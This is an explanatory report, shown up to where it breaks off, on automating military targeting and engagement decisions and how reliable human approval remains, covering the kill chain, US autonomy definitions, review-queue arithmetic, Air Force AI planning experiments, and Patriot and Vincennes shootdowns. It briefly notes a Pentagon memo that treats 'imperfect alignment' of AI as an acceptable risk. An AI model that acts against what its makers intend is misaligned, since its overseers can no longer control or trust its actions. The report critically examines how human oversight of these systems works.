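# Automating Military Command-and-Control Decisions and the Reliability of Human Oversight

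## Who decides what between detection and strike

Command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems through which commanders direct forces and authorise action. Its gravest decisions are what a force may attack and when it fires. Armed forces increasingly use software, much of it built on artificial intelligence (AI), to pick objects out of sensor data, identify them, rank them and propose a weapon for attacking them. Some weapons can choose and attack a target without further human instruction. Officials tend to respond to concerns about this by saying that a person stays in charge. How much control that person has depends on what they do, when they do it and what they know at the time.

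The military calls the steps from detecting an object to striking it and assessing the result the kill chain. The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Each involves at least one decision, which in most steps either a person or a machine could make.

### One launcher, six steps

Picture a truck-mounted launcher for anti-aircraft missiles that drives out of its shelter in the middle of a war.

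Before a satellite or drone can *find* a target, commanders set the priorities and their staff choose where the sensors will look. Then someone watching the video, or recognition software running over it, flags a particular shape for a closer look.

To *fix* the launcher is to establish what it is and exactly where it is. The staff turn more sensors on it to identify whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of vehicle it is and, if they can tell, what its crew intends to do. All the later steps depend on this judgement. If the vehicle is really a lorry carrying a crane, careful work in those steps will still end in a strike on the lorry. Staff in the air operations centre, the headquarters that runs the air campaign, can often also decide whether the launcher justifies pulling a drone off other work, though sometimes that decision goes up to the air commander.

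Next, the sensors *track* the vehicle continuously. If they lose it under trees, the staff may have to fix it again, or even find it again, and decide whether the truck that emerges is the same one.

In the *target* step, staff check the launcher against the no-strike list, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when a force may fire). They estimate the harm to nearby people and property, match an available weapon to the effect they want, draw up options and obtain approval. The Air Force warns that this can be the slowest of the six steps because it has so many requirements.

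In the *engage* step, someone confirms that the target is hostile and orders the attack, and the weapon's operator carries it out. The staff then use new sensor data to *assess* whether the strike worked and whether to recommend another.

In practice, the steps do not always happen in this order. An armed drone may find and fix the launcher almost at once, then attack without a lengthy approval process. When a target will be gone in minutes, the Air Force wants its staff to run steps at the same time.

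### What to attack, and whether to fire now

Discussions of military AI often blur two of the decisions in this sequence. A targeting decision is the choice of what a force may attack, and an engagement decision is the choice to fire at a particular object now.

Detection and strike can be days apart. In what the U.S. Air Force calls deliberate targeting, planners have time to add a target to the air tasking order, the schedule of missions for a given day. Most of these planning cycles last roughly 72 to 96 hours, and a headquarters usually has five orders in progress at once, at stages ranging from early strategy to assessment. A commander may therefore approve a bridge as a target on Monday for a strike on Thursday. Once the joint force commander has approved the planned missions, the authority to engage normally passes to the crews who fly them. They decide on the day whether conditions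 still allow an attack under their instructions.

The launcher appeared too late for any of that, so it falls under dynamic targeting, where the same questions arise in the same order but within minutes. The targeting and engagement decisions then happen almost at once, and sometimes the same person makes both. Air Force doctrine gives the authority to engage to whichever command post has the best information and a direct link to the shooter. For certain sensitive targets, someone above the joint force commander may hold that authority.

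Software can be used in either decision. A program that produces a list of suggested target buildings overnight shapes targeting decisions but has no part in firing. A ship's defensive gun that automatically fires on an incoming missile makes engagement decisions, within limits that people set beforehand.

### Software that advises and weapons that select

The list-making program is a decision-support system, which ranks, recommends or plans but leaves the formal decision to a person. A recent American example is Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", but it "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The older Maven Smart System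 is similar. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how a user can pick an object that AI has detected and compare ways to strike it on one screen.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets a person stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

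Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends on who selects the target. If the operator does, the weapon can still find possible targets, track and identify them, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected ones and time the shot. Homing missiles that steer themselves after launch also count as semi-autonomous, provided the crew fire them in a way that makes it likely that only the chosen target will enter the seeker's view.

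An operator can also select a specific group of targets instead of choosing them one at a time. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case where this rule is hard to apply. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks across the area, it is unclear whether the operator or the drones selected those tanks.

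The directive does not cover Agent Network because it excludes systems that are not weapons. Software that proposes targets to a commander therefore falls outside it, even when its proposals determine which weapon fires at which target. Critics have objected to this gap, and in 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

### In, on and out of the loop

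Most public discussion uses a looser vocabulary. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces it to a 1965 review of AI written for NASA, which split control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. The loop is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches these terms to the Pentagon's categories as follows.

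| Loop term | Pentagon category | Who selects the target | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous | An operator | Withhold approval, so that no attack happens |
| Human on the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Watch, and halt an engagement |
| Human out of the loop | Autonomous | The weapon | Nothing, once the weapon is active |

US policy bans none of the three, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes, against a number of news reports.

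Weapons fit these rows only roughly, and an observer cannot tell from the hardware alone which row a weapon belongs in. Israel's Harpy drone could detect and attack radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s, so weapons in the autonomous row are not new. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as able to fly a whole mission with an operator on the loop. But the company's chief executive said in 2023, according to Just Security, that the operator must still make the final decision on each target. The same aircraft could sit in either of the first two rows, depending on the user's procedures. Outsiders may not be able to check how a weapon was used. After a United Nations report in 2021 described attacks in Libya by Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that had no data link to an operator, some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, but the manufacturer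 disputes this.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would drop terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop," partly because which one applies depends on where one draws the loop. A driver who sets adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering and switching the system on, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance. The same ambiguity arises when a fighter pilot "calls plays" for a group of uncrewed aircraft. DiNapoli's more damaging objection is that the terms set no standard for the quality of the human part, so a person who studies the evidence for an hour and a person who clicks "approve" without looking are both in the loop.

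The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe what a weapon does if the person overseeing it does nothing. It holds fire when the person is in the loop and fires when the person is on the loop. That difference matters a good deal, but we can't infer from it how often the person would notice a mistake.

### Four functions that machines can take over separately

Drawing on research on cockpits and control rooms, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a finer tool for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. A designer can automate each one to a different degree. For example, a thermal camera gathers information, a program analyses it by labelling the images, a planner helps with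 the choice by ranking the available weapons, and an automatic loader acts on the choice.

The degree of automation matters most when choosing what to do. The paper sets out a ten-point scale for this. At the first point the computer offers no help, and over the next three it lists every option, narrows them to a few, and suggests one. At the fifth it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at the sixth it gives the person a limited time to veto before going ahead. The boundary between a human in the loop and a human on the loop falls between the fifth and sixth points. At the fifth point and below, the decision formally remains with a person, even if the computer has already discarded all the alternatives but one.

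In one demonstration during a US Army test in the Arizona desert in 2020, software identified a target and recommended a weapon before a person became involved. Stars and Stripes' *In Arizona desert, the Army prepares to fight much faster* reported that sensors on a satellite in low orbit spotted an object. A program called Firestorm determined that it was an enemy air defence weapon, ranked it as a target the force needed to destroy, and recommended a self-propelled howitzer for the strike. A commander then decided to strike, and soldiers fired the gun. The sequence took less than a minute.

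C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) divides the labour a little differently, with another program, Prometheus, identifying threats and Firestorm choosing the weapon to use against them. In either account, machines gathered and analysed the information and made most of the choices, while people gave final approval and fired the weapon. This nominally kept a human in the loop, and the howitzer was not an autonomous weapon. But by the time the commander first saw the object, machines had labelled it a hostile air defence system, put it at the top of the list and picked a gun to fire at it. Any mistake about what the satellite had seen would have happened before the commander was involved. Because the demonstration was staged, it cannot show how often such mistakes would occur or how often a commander would spot them. It does show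 that a system can require human approval even when almost all the work leading up to that approval is automated.

### When a human check makes a system safer

Reliability here is the probability that a system performs correctly under stated conditions for a stated use. People add an approval step to try to raise it. Let *e* be the share of the machine's proposals that are wrong, and *c* the share of those wrong proposals that the reviewer catches. The share of all proposals that are wrong and still go through is *e* × (1 − *c*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that software makes 1,000 proposals and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors lets 10 through, and one who catches 10% lets 45 through. If the reviewer catches none, all 50 go through, just as they would without a reviewer, even though the approval step was followed every time.

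So the argument about human oversight is largely an argument about *c*. It cannot rise much above zero unless the person has the information, the authority and the time to reject what the machine proposes. (These are not sufficient. People also follow a machine's advice against the evidence in front of them, a tendency known as automation bias.)

Information is the easiest of these to overlook. A commander who sees only a red symbol that the software placed on a map has nothing independent to check it against. To spot the mistake about the crane lorry, the commander needs the image, a second sensor, or some indication of how confident the identification was and what else the object might have been. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop* that early decision-support systems in intelligence work have already narrowed the options people perceive before any human review begins.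 They define meaningful involvement as the sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override the system's output, and they accept that people may exercise it earlier, when they design the system. By that definition, a well-chosen limit set during design may count for more than a rushed approval just before a strike.

A reviewer has authority only if the rules for that class of target allow them to reject the machine's recommendation, and they can do so without first having to prove it wrong. An officer who can approve alone but needs a superior's consent to decline will mostly approve, even if the interface has a reject button.

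The U.S. Air Force accepts that faster decisions bring more risk because they leave less time to coordinate. It tells commanders to weigh dangers including firing on friendly forces, harming non-combatants and using a poorly suited weapon. Commanders must balance these against the danger that, if they wait, the launcher will drive away or fire first.

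## Why the time for human approval shrinks

When an enemy crew may drive away or fire first, the attacker has limited time to decide whether to strike. A defender can have even less time. If an anti-ship missile flies at 300 metres a second and first becomes visible to the ship's radar 30 kilometres away, it arrives in 100 seconds, or in 33 seconds at three times that speed. Detection, identification, the decision to fire and the interceptor's flight must all fit into that time.

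Most targeting decisions have no such time limit, yet people are getting less time for them too. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI is doing more of the work of identifying and recommending targets and leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

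How long a staff has to check a program's proposal depends on how many other proposals are waiting and how fast the commander believes the enemy is moving. Even if the program does in one minute what used to take the staff 19, they may not get the 18 minutes saved to check the result.

### The arithmetic of a review queue

Suppose a headquarters receives *L* proposals per hour, and each of *n* reviewers can clear *m* per hour. Together they can clear *n* × *m* per hour. If *L* exceeds that, the backlog grows by the difference every hour.

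In a hypothetical case, software sends four reviewers 120 target nominations (proposed targets awaiting review and approval) an hour. Each nomination takes one reviewer three minutes, so the team clears 80 an hour and the backlog grows by 40. After six hours, 240 nominations are waiting, and the next one to arrive will wait three hours for review. If it concerns a mobile launcher, the launcher will have moved long before then.

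The commander could add two reviewers, if two more trained people are available, but that would only keep the backlog from growing. The same four reviewers could keep up by spending two minutes on each nomination instead of three. They could also approve nominations in batches, such as ten vehicles in one depot with a single signature. This is reasonable if the same evidence covers all ten vehicles but dangerous if one is an ambulance.

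The commander can instead stop reviewing some classes of proposal. This could mean letting the software discard its low-ranked nominations, in which case the force misses some targets, or letting it approve its high-confidence nominations, which delegates those decisions to the machine.

Shorter reviews will probably catch a smaller share of errors, although they look like the mildest of these remedies because a person must still approve. If 5% of the 120 nominations an hour are wrong, reviewers face six errors an hour. They would miss about one if they caught 80% in three-minute reviews, and three if they caught only half in two-minute reviews.

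Delays build up even before *L* reaches the limit, because proposals arrive in bunches. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer, random arrivals and random review times, a proposal takes an average of 1/(*m* − *L*) hours from arrival to clearance. If the reviewer can clear 20 proposals an hour, the average is six minutes when 10 arrive per hour, 30 minutes when 18 arrive, and an hour when 19 arrive. A headquarters that wants answers in an average of six minutes therefore has to leave this reviewer idle half the time, which few are likely to do in wartime.

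Military command systems handle large volumes of data and targets. The Maven system at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in industry told CSIS that the number has risen considerably since. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* reports a claim that the US struck over 1,000 targets in 24 hours at the start of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 42 an hour.

### What the Air Force measured

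The most detailed public figures on how fast software can fill such a queue come from a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each two-week sprint, programmers from the Air Force and several companies write planning tools, and air battle managers, who match aircraft and weapons to tasks during a fight, try them out in simulations. Each 2025 sprint focused on one function from an Air Force model that divides command and control into 52 decisions.

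The Air Force's DASH-1 experiment, in April 2025, concerned which actions are possible and permissible against a given object. A US and Canadian staff worked through one scenario by hand, then a similar one with software. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, they decided seven times faster with the software, handled twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions. The Air Force said the machines' errors were on par with human errors. Part of the gain may have come from practice, since the staff had already worked through a similar scenario before using the software.

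In DASH-2, that July, six companies and one military team built tools to choose the best available weapon for an identified target. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who helps lead the project, told reporters that people made three courses of action (worked-out options for using forces) in about 16 minutes, while software made ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates this as a 400-fold difference in options per second. The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reports that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

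Other figures from the same event don't match these. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, put the speed-up at sixteen-fold and the increase in solutions at thirty-fold. The figures above imply a 120-fold speed-up, from 16 minutes to eight seconds, and only about a threefold increase in options, from three to ten. Neither officer explained the difference, but they may have been measuring different things, such as the time until a battle manager picks an option rather than the time until the software lists one.

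One vendor's software produces 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, or 300 per problem. Spending a minute on each would occupy 100 reviewers for the full hour. The software ranks its options, so nobody expects a staff to read them all. But a single battle manager who read only the top five for each problem would have 36 seconds per option, and would never learn whether the best plan for a problem was among the 295 ranked lower.

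Some of the plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of software that picks a weapon with an infrared seeker without allowing for cloud. A reviewer could easily miss that error because the choice would be fine on a clear day. The Air Force rated the software's accuracy as about equal to that of people. Ohlund said a single fix could have raised one vendor's share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. If that vendor was one of the two prolific ones, around 1,800 of its solutions in that hour were invalid, and several hundred might have remained after the fix. Claude blamed the errors on the two-week deadline and expected later versions to do better, but wanted a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future".

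In DASH-3, which began in September 2025, the task was to build whole courses of action, including supporting aircraft, fuel, routes and timing. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain faced problems ranging from an ordinary airstrike to protecting a disabled navy ship adrift. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, Henley reports that the software produced its options in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's options were "viable and tactically valid". People took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

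If that gap held for trained crews on real networks, it would be hard to justify having people who get about half their own plans right check a tool that gets nearly all of its plans right. But Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under stress. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar briefing material, and the operators forgot much of it under pressure. The company with the 97% score had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. None of the tools was ready for operations.

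The published accounts also leave out most of what a reader would need to judge the result, including the protocol, the number of participants, the number of options scored, who decided whether a plan was viable, and whether those judges knew which plans came from a machine. They give only the best tool's score and compare it with an overall figure for people. The top scorer among seven teams will look good partly through luck, especially if the judges scored few plans. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best crew, or a typical tool with a typical crew.

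People with a 48% pass rate could still have found a viable option for more than half the problems. If a crew offers three options and each independently has a 48% chance of being viable, at least one will work 86% of the time. Knowing which one is harder, and the accounts give no figures for how often the battle managers spotted a machine plan that would have failed. The Air Force collected data on operators' performance and workload in DASH-2 but published only its conclusions.

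### Where the saved minutes go

In May 2026, an Air Force experiment called MASH combined three kinds of tools into one workflow. The first recommended options for dealing with a target, the second ranked the available weapons and other capabilities, and the third added the supporting forces. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Capt. Adam Sochia said a team could now finish five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour it had needed for one.

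So the crew used the time the software saved to do more taskings, at about ten minutes each. They may still have checked each plan properly, since the tools presumably took over much of the looking up. But they could instead have done two taskings in the hour and spent the remaining time looking for mistakes. Sochia's numbers reflect a choice about workload at least as much as the software. They are also one officer's impression, and the Air Force was still analysing its data. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the operators were also the evaluators, and that the developers sat directly behind them.

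Joining tools together also makes the final check harder. Ohlund counts 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out, and generating courses of action is only one of them. If software performed all 13, each step came out right 97% of the time, and nobody corrected errors along the way, only about 67% of finished plans would be free of error. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which real errors won't be. Still, a person checking the finished plan should expect a higher error rate than any single tool's score suggests.

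Ohlund said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that the project is moving from a human in the loop towards a human on the loop. In Ohlund's usage, a human on the loop receives recommendations that a computer has already triaged, prioritised and sequenced, and "will then just make some final decisions". The word "some" leaves it unclear whether a person must still approve every action. If so, that person is still in the loop by the usual definition, but has much less to do. Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosts the experiments, said in the same article that a human will always be the final decision-maker.

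The Air Force held another DASH sprint in July 2026, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no speed or accuracy figures for it. Ohlund wants future experiments to pose ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would be more realistic, but they would also make a score like 97% harder to define.

### Agents that draft the plans

Other new tools use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little prompting, to do staff work that once took days or weeks. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, had hired Scale AI to build one such tool, Thunderforge. The US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were to use it first. It combines Scale AI's agents with software from Anduril and language models from Microsoft.

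According to *Media Monitor* (2026), planning teams in an independent test completed their mission analysis 36% faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. The figure appeared in publicity for a Scale AI e-book, and the publicity does not name who ran the test, so it is best read as a vendor's claim. The gain is also far smaller than 400-fold, possibly because the test timed the whole team's work rather than only how long the software took to produce options.

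The Pentagon's Agent Network has a wider scope, which the Department of War (2026) defined in the January memo that created the network as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A defence intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*) that many Pentagon offices are now building their own agents. The official said that tracking each agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

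The Army's efforts are at an earlier stage. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes a research testbed, COA-GPT, that lets leaders direct planning agents by sketching on a shared map. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes another tool, still in development, that would let commanders simulate their options during a live operation. Such a simulation could also help reviewers, because they could test a proposal as well as read it.

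Russia wants speed for a different reason. Analysts trace its Svod system partly to Russian officers' failure to make timely decisions in individual engagements. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, by the Canadian peace-research group Project Ploughshares, says Russia is reportedly rolling out Svod to merge data from drones, sensors and battlefield reports into one picture for commanders and forward units. Svod is less centralised than some of the American systems, and Ploughshares warns that spreading decisions across a network can make it harder to tell who is responsible for them.

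The public evidence about China is weaker. Small Wars Journal describes China and Russia as "pouring billions" into AI and real-time networks to outpace the United States. Spending on that scale would show intent, but an American planner can't infer from it how quickly or how well a Chinese headquarters makes decisions.

### Does the faster side win?

The January memo summarizes the American position as "speed wins". It tells the department to treat moving too slowly as more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its makers intend. The forces are to receive new commercial models within 30 days of public release. That could make review harder, because staff who have spent months learning where one model goes wrong may have to start again with the next.

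If a force observes, decides and acts faster than its enemy, it can change the situation before the enemy's last order takes effect, so the enemy keeps responding to conditions that no longer exist. Scale AI compares this advantage to a chess game in which one player makes three moves for every one by the other. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that events across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace already move too fast for people to follow unaided. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity’s Last Order*, expects artificial general intelligence to push war beyond human speed altogether, which would make it vital for commanders to state their intent clearly beforehand.

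The argument is strongest where a delay of minutes loses the target or the ship. Elsewhere the comparison with chess fails, because a commander, unlike a chess player, works from partial information and uses up weapons with each strike. Striking a misidentified lorry three times in quick succession is worse than not striking at all. Faster software can't reveal what is under the trees if no sensor has covered that area yet.

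Munitions and schedules also limit the benefit of faster decisions. If a brigade has 40 rockets for the day, approving a forty-first target in eight seconds achieves nothing. In a 72-hour air tasking cycle, cutting one round of planning from 19 minutes to one saves 0.4% of the time. Staff make many such decisions in a cycle, so the total saving would be larger, but crews still need time to rest and load bombs. If a launcher will leave in half an hour, however, saving 18 minutes could determine whether the strike happens.

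*Beyond Targeting*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, examines two of these slower processes, ammunition resupply and the air tasking cycle. It finds that decision-support systems could speed up both with fewer staff and without losing human judgement. This counts against the idea that forces must shorten the approval of strikes to gain speed. Getting shells to the guns a day earlier would save far more time than shortening a three-minute review.

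Some delays are deliberate. A government may want a day to negotiate, or may require a senior official to approve a strike on a sensitive target because it could widen the war. Annett favours acting at machine tempo where possible, but notes that faster commitment also leaves less opportunity for political intervention. He would keep a human in the loop for decisions that risk escalation.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that commanders develop their intuition through practice and that reliance on AI gradually erodes it. If they are right, officers who spend years approving machine-made plans will become worse at noticing bad ones.

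The fear of falling behind that drives shorter reviews has some basis, since Russia is fielding Svod in the middle of a war. Zena Assaad, a professor quoted by Ploughshares, goes too far in calling it "fabricated". But the fear can reinforce itself. If two rivals each cut their reviews from ten minutes to one because they expect the other to do so, neither gains a lead and both let more errors through. Stock traders competed on speed in a similar way, but between armed forces this competition adds a risk of escalation.

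The experiments also haven't tested the claim that speed wins. The published DASH figures cover how many options each side produced, how fast, and how many were valid. They don't show whether a fast staff beat a slower, more careful one in the simulated battle. The January memo makes deployment velocity and operational cycle time a focus of the monthly reports on its leading AI projects. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, as quoted by Air University, counts barriers in "test and evaluation" among the operational risks to remove. Annett wants the department to measure the quality of decisions as well.

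## Air defence: engagement decisions under preset rules

A crew who first see a missile 33 seconds before it hits their ship have no time to review the decision to fire. Armed forces therefore first delegated engagement decisions to machines in air defence, and they have now done so for about half a century.

The American Safeguard system, which the Army briefly deployed in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles, needed a person's permission to start an engagement and then did nearly everything else itself. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode of Patriot, a later system that defends against aircraft and missiles, to Safeguard's control logic. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. A Patriot battery combines a radar, a control station and several launchers. Aegis is the equivalent on American cruisers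 and destroyers. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes Aegis as an automated system designed to work "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets.

### From radar echo to launch

An engagement begins when the computer joins successive radar echoes into a track, a running estimate of where an object is and where it is going. According to Army figures in UPI (2003), Patriot could then handle 90 to 125 tracks at once and support up to nine of its own missiles in the last phase of their flight.

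The computer then classifies each track, largely by speed, altitude and flight path, since a ballistic missile falls faster and more steeply than an aircraft normally flies. The battery also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that transmits a coded radio signal to which a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence of a threat, because neither a missile nor a friendly jet with a broken transponder will reply. Crews can also go by location, because friendly aircraft keep to agreed routes.

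Next, the computer compares the track with preset rules, which determine what counts as hostile and what the battery may engage. If the rules allow the battery to engage the track, the computer works out when to fire and from which launcher.

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the human on the loop. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight. Hawley's main criticism of the design is that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-none, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement already under way.

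### The commander decides in advance

Once a system can fire by itself, commanders have to apply their judgement when setting its rules, which the US Navy calls doctrine. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a military specification for combat-system manuals, requires the manuals to explain how a crew enters doctrine by hand to select and adjust the ship's automated reactions. According to NDIA, an American defence-industry association, trained people linked separate systems on earlier ships, whereas automation does this on Aegis ships, within the limits of doctrine.

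Suppose a ship's captain off a hostile coast sets the air-defence system to engage anything that approaches from the north, below 50 metres, faster than 250 metres a second, and without answering an IFF (identification friend or foe) query. This rule is invented, and real ones are secret. The minimum speed excludes helicopters and light aircraft, but not a fast jet flying low with a failed transponder. The northern sector excludes the route friendly pilots take back to their carrier, but only until the carrier moves. In effect, the captain has decided in advance to engage every object that fits the description until someone changes the rule, including objects the captain never considered. A broader rule lets fewer missiles through but puts more friendly aircraft at risk.

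Close-in guns leave even less to decide at the moment of firing. These rapid-fire guns have their own radar and shoot at missiles that have got past a ship's other defences, when impact is seconds away. The crew mainly chooses which mode to leave the gun in. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) records that one of the two close-in guns on the cruiser USS Vincennes was out of order. The other was in automatic anti-air mode with "hold fire" on, which meant the automation was ready but the crew had withheld permission to shoot.

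*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes preset rules as the model for autonomous weapons generally. Commanders would write "advance control directives" before a system is deployed, and their responsibility would be based on those instructions. The proposal depends heavily on how well commanders foresee the conditions in which the weapon will apply the directives.

### Patriot in 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the jet marked on their screen as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmitters, heading straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, got no answer and fired, killing both airmen.

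The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the classification rules were much too broad. The programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide instead of the ones Iraq was known to have, and a jet descending to land fitted the profile. The Tornado's transponder was faulty, probably because of a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought this made the accident more likely, although the codes would not have helped if the transponder had lost power completely.

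The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had little other information with which to check the symbol on the screen. They had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had focused on generic threats and covered false alarms too little. The crew broke no rule, and US investigators found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

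After this, commanders wanted a further check before Patriot fired again. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the computer could classify and assign targets but not fire. In April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the engagement from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley explains that the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired an interceptor. Its seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

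The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement was weak confirmation if all three posts relied on similar radar data. The standby arrangement looked like a human approval step, but the person giving the approval did not realise that it was one. An Army board still recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair and attributed it to hindsight.

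The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. The board made three criticisms concerning the shootdowns. The encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Air-defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but over Iraq there were about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine missile engagements.

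That ratio explains how a system can be very accurate even when a large share of its engagements are mistakes. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, although two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is only about one in 20,000. To reduce that share to 1% with the same nine missiles, Patriot could have made only one mistake in roughly 450,000 sorties. Tests on a range where nearly every target is a missile would provide very little information about how often the system engages friendly aircraft.

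The Board's remedy was more operator involvement and control. Hawley agrees that the crews had trusted the machine naively, but he is less hopeful about the remedy because people are very bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. A general asked at the time how to keep a crew vigilant through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic, which Hawley considers unrealistic to expect. In his view, a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into "a de facto fully automated system", whatever its official mode.

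Hawley had warned about most of this in a 1992 paper, after the first Gulf War. The Army then reduced its crews' experience and training. After 2003 it taught operators to question the system's classifications and added oversight of the decision to fire. But in 2017 Hawley was still seeing similar errors when tests departed from the script.

He does not want to abolish the automatic mode, since a mass missile attack could overwhelm a crew that insisted on approving every shot. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took the opposite approach and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Getting permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile's flight, so the rule put the units at risk, though by luck no more missiles came.

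### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the cruiser Vincennes mistook an airliner for a fighter even though their data were correct. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that served both airliners and fighters. Seven minutes later the ship's missiles destroyed the airliner, killing about 290 people.

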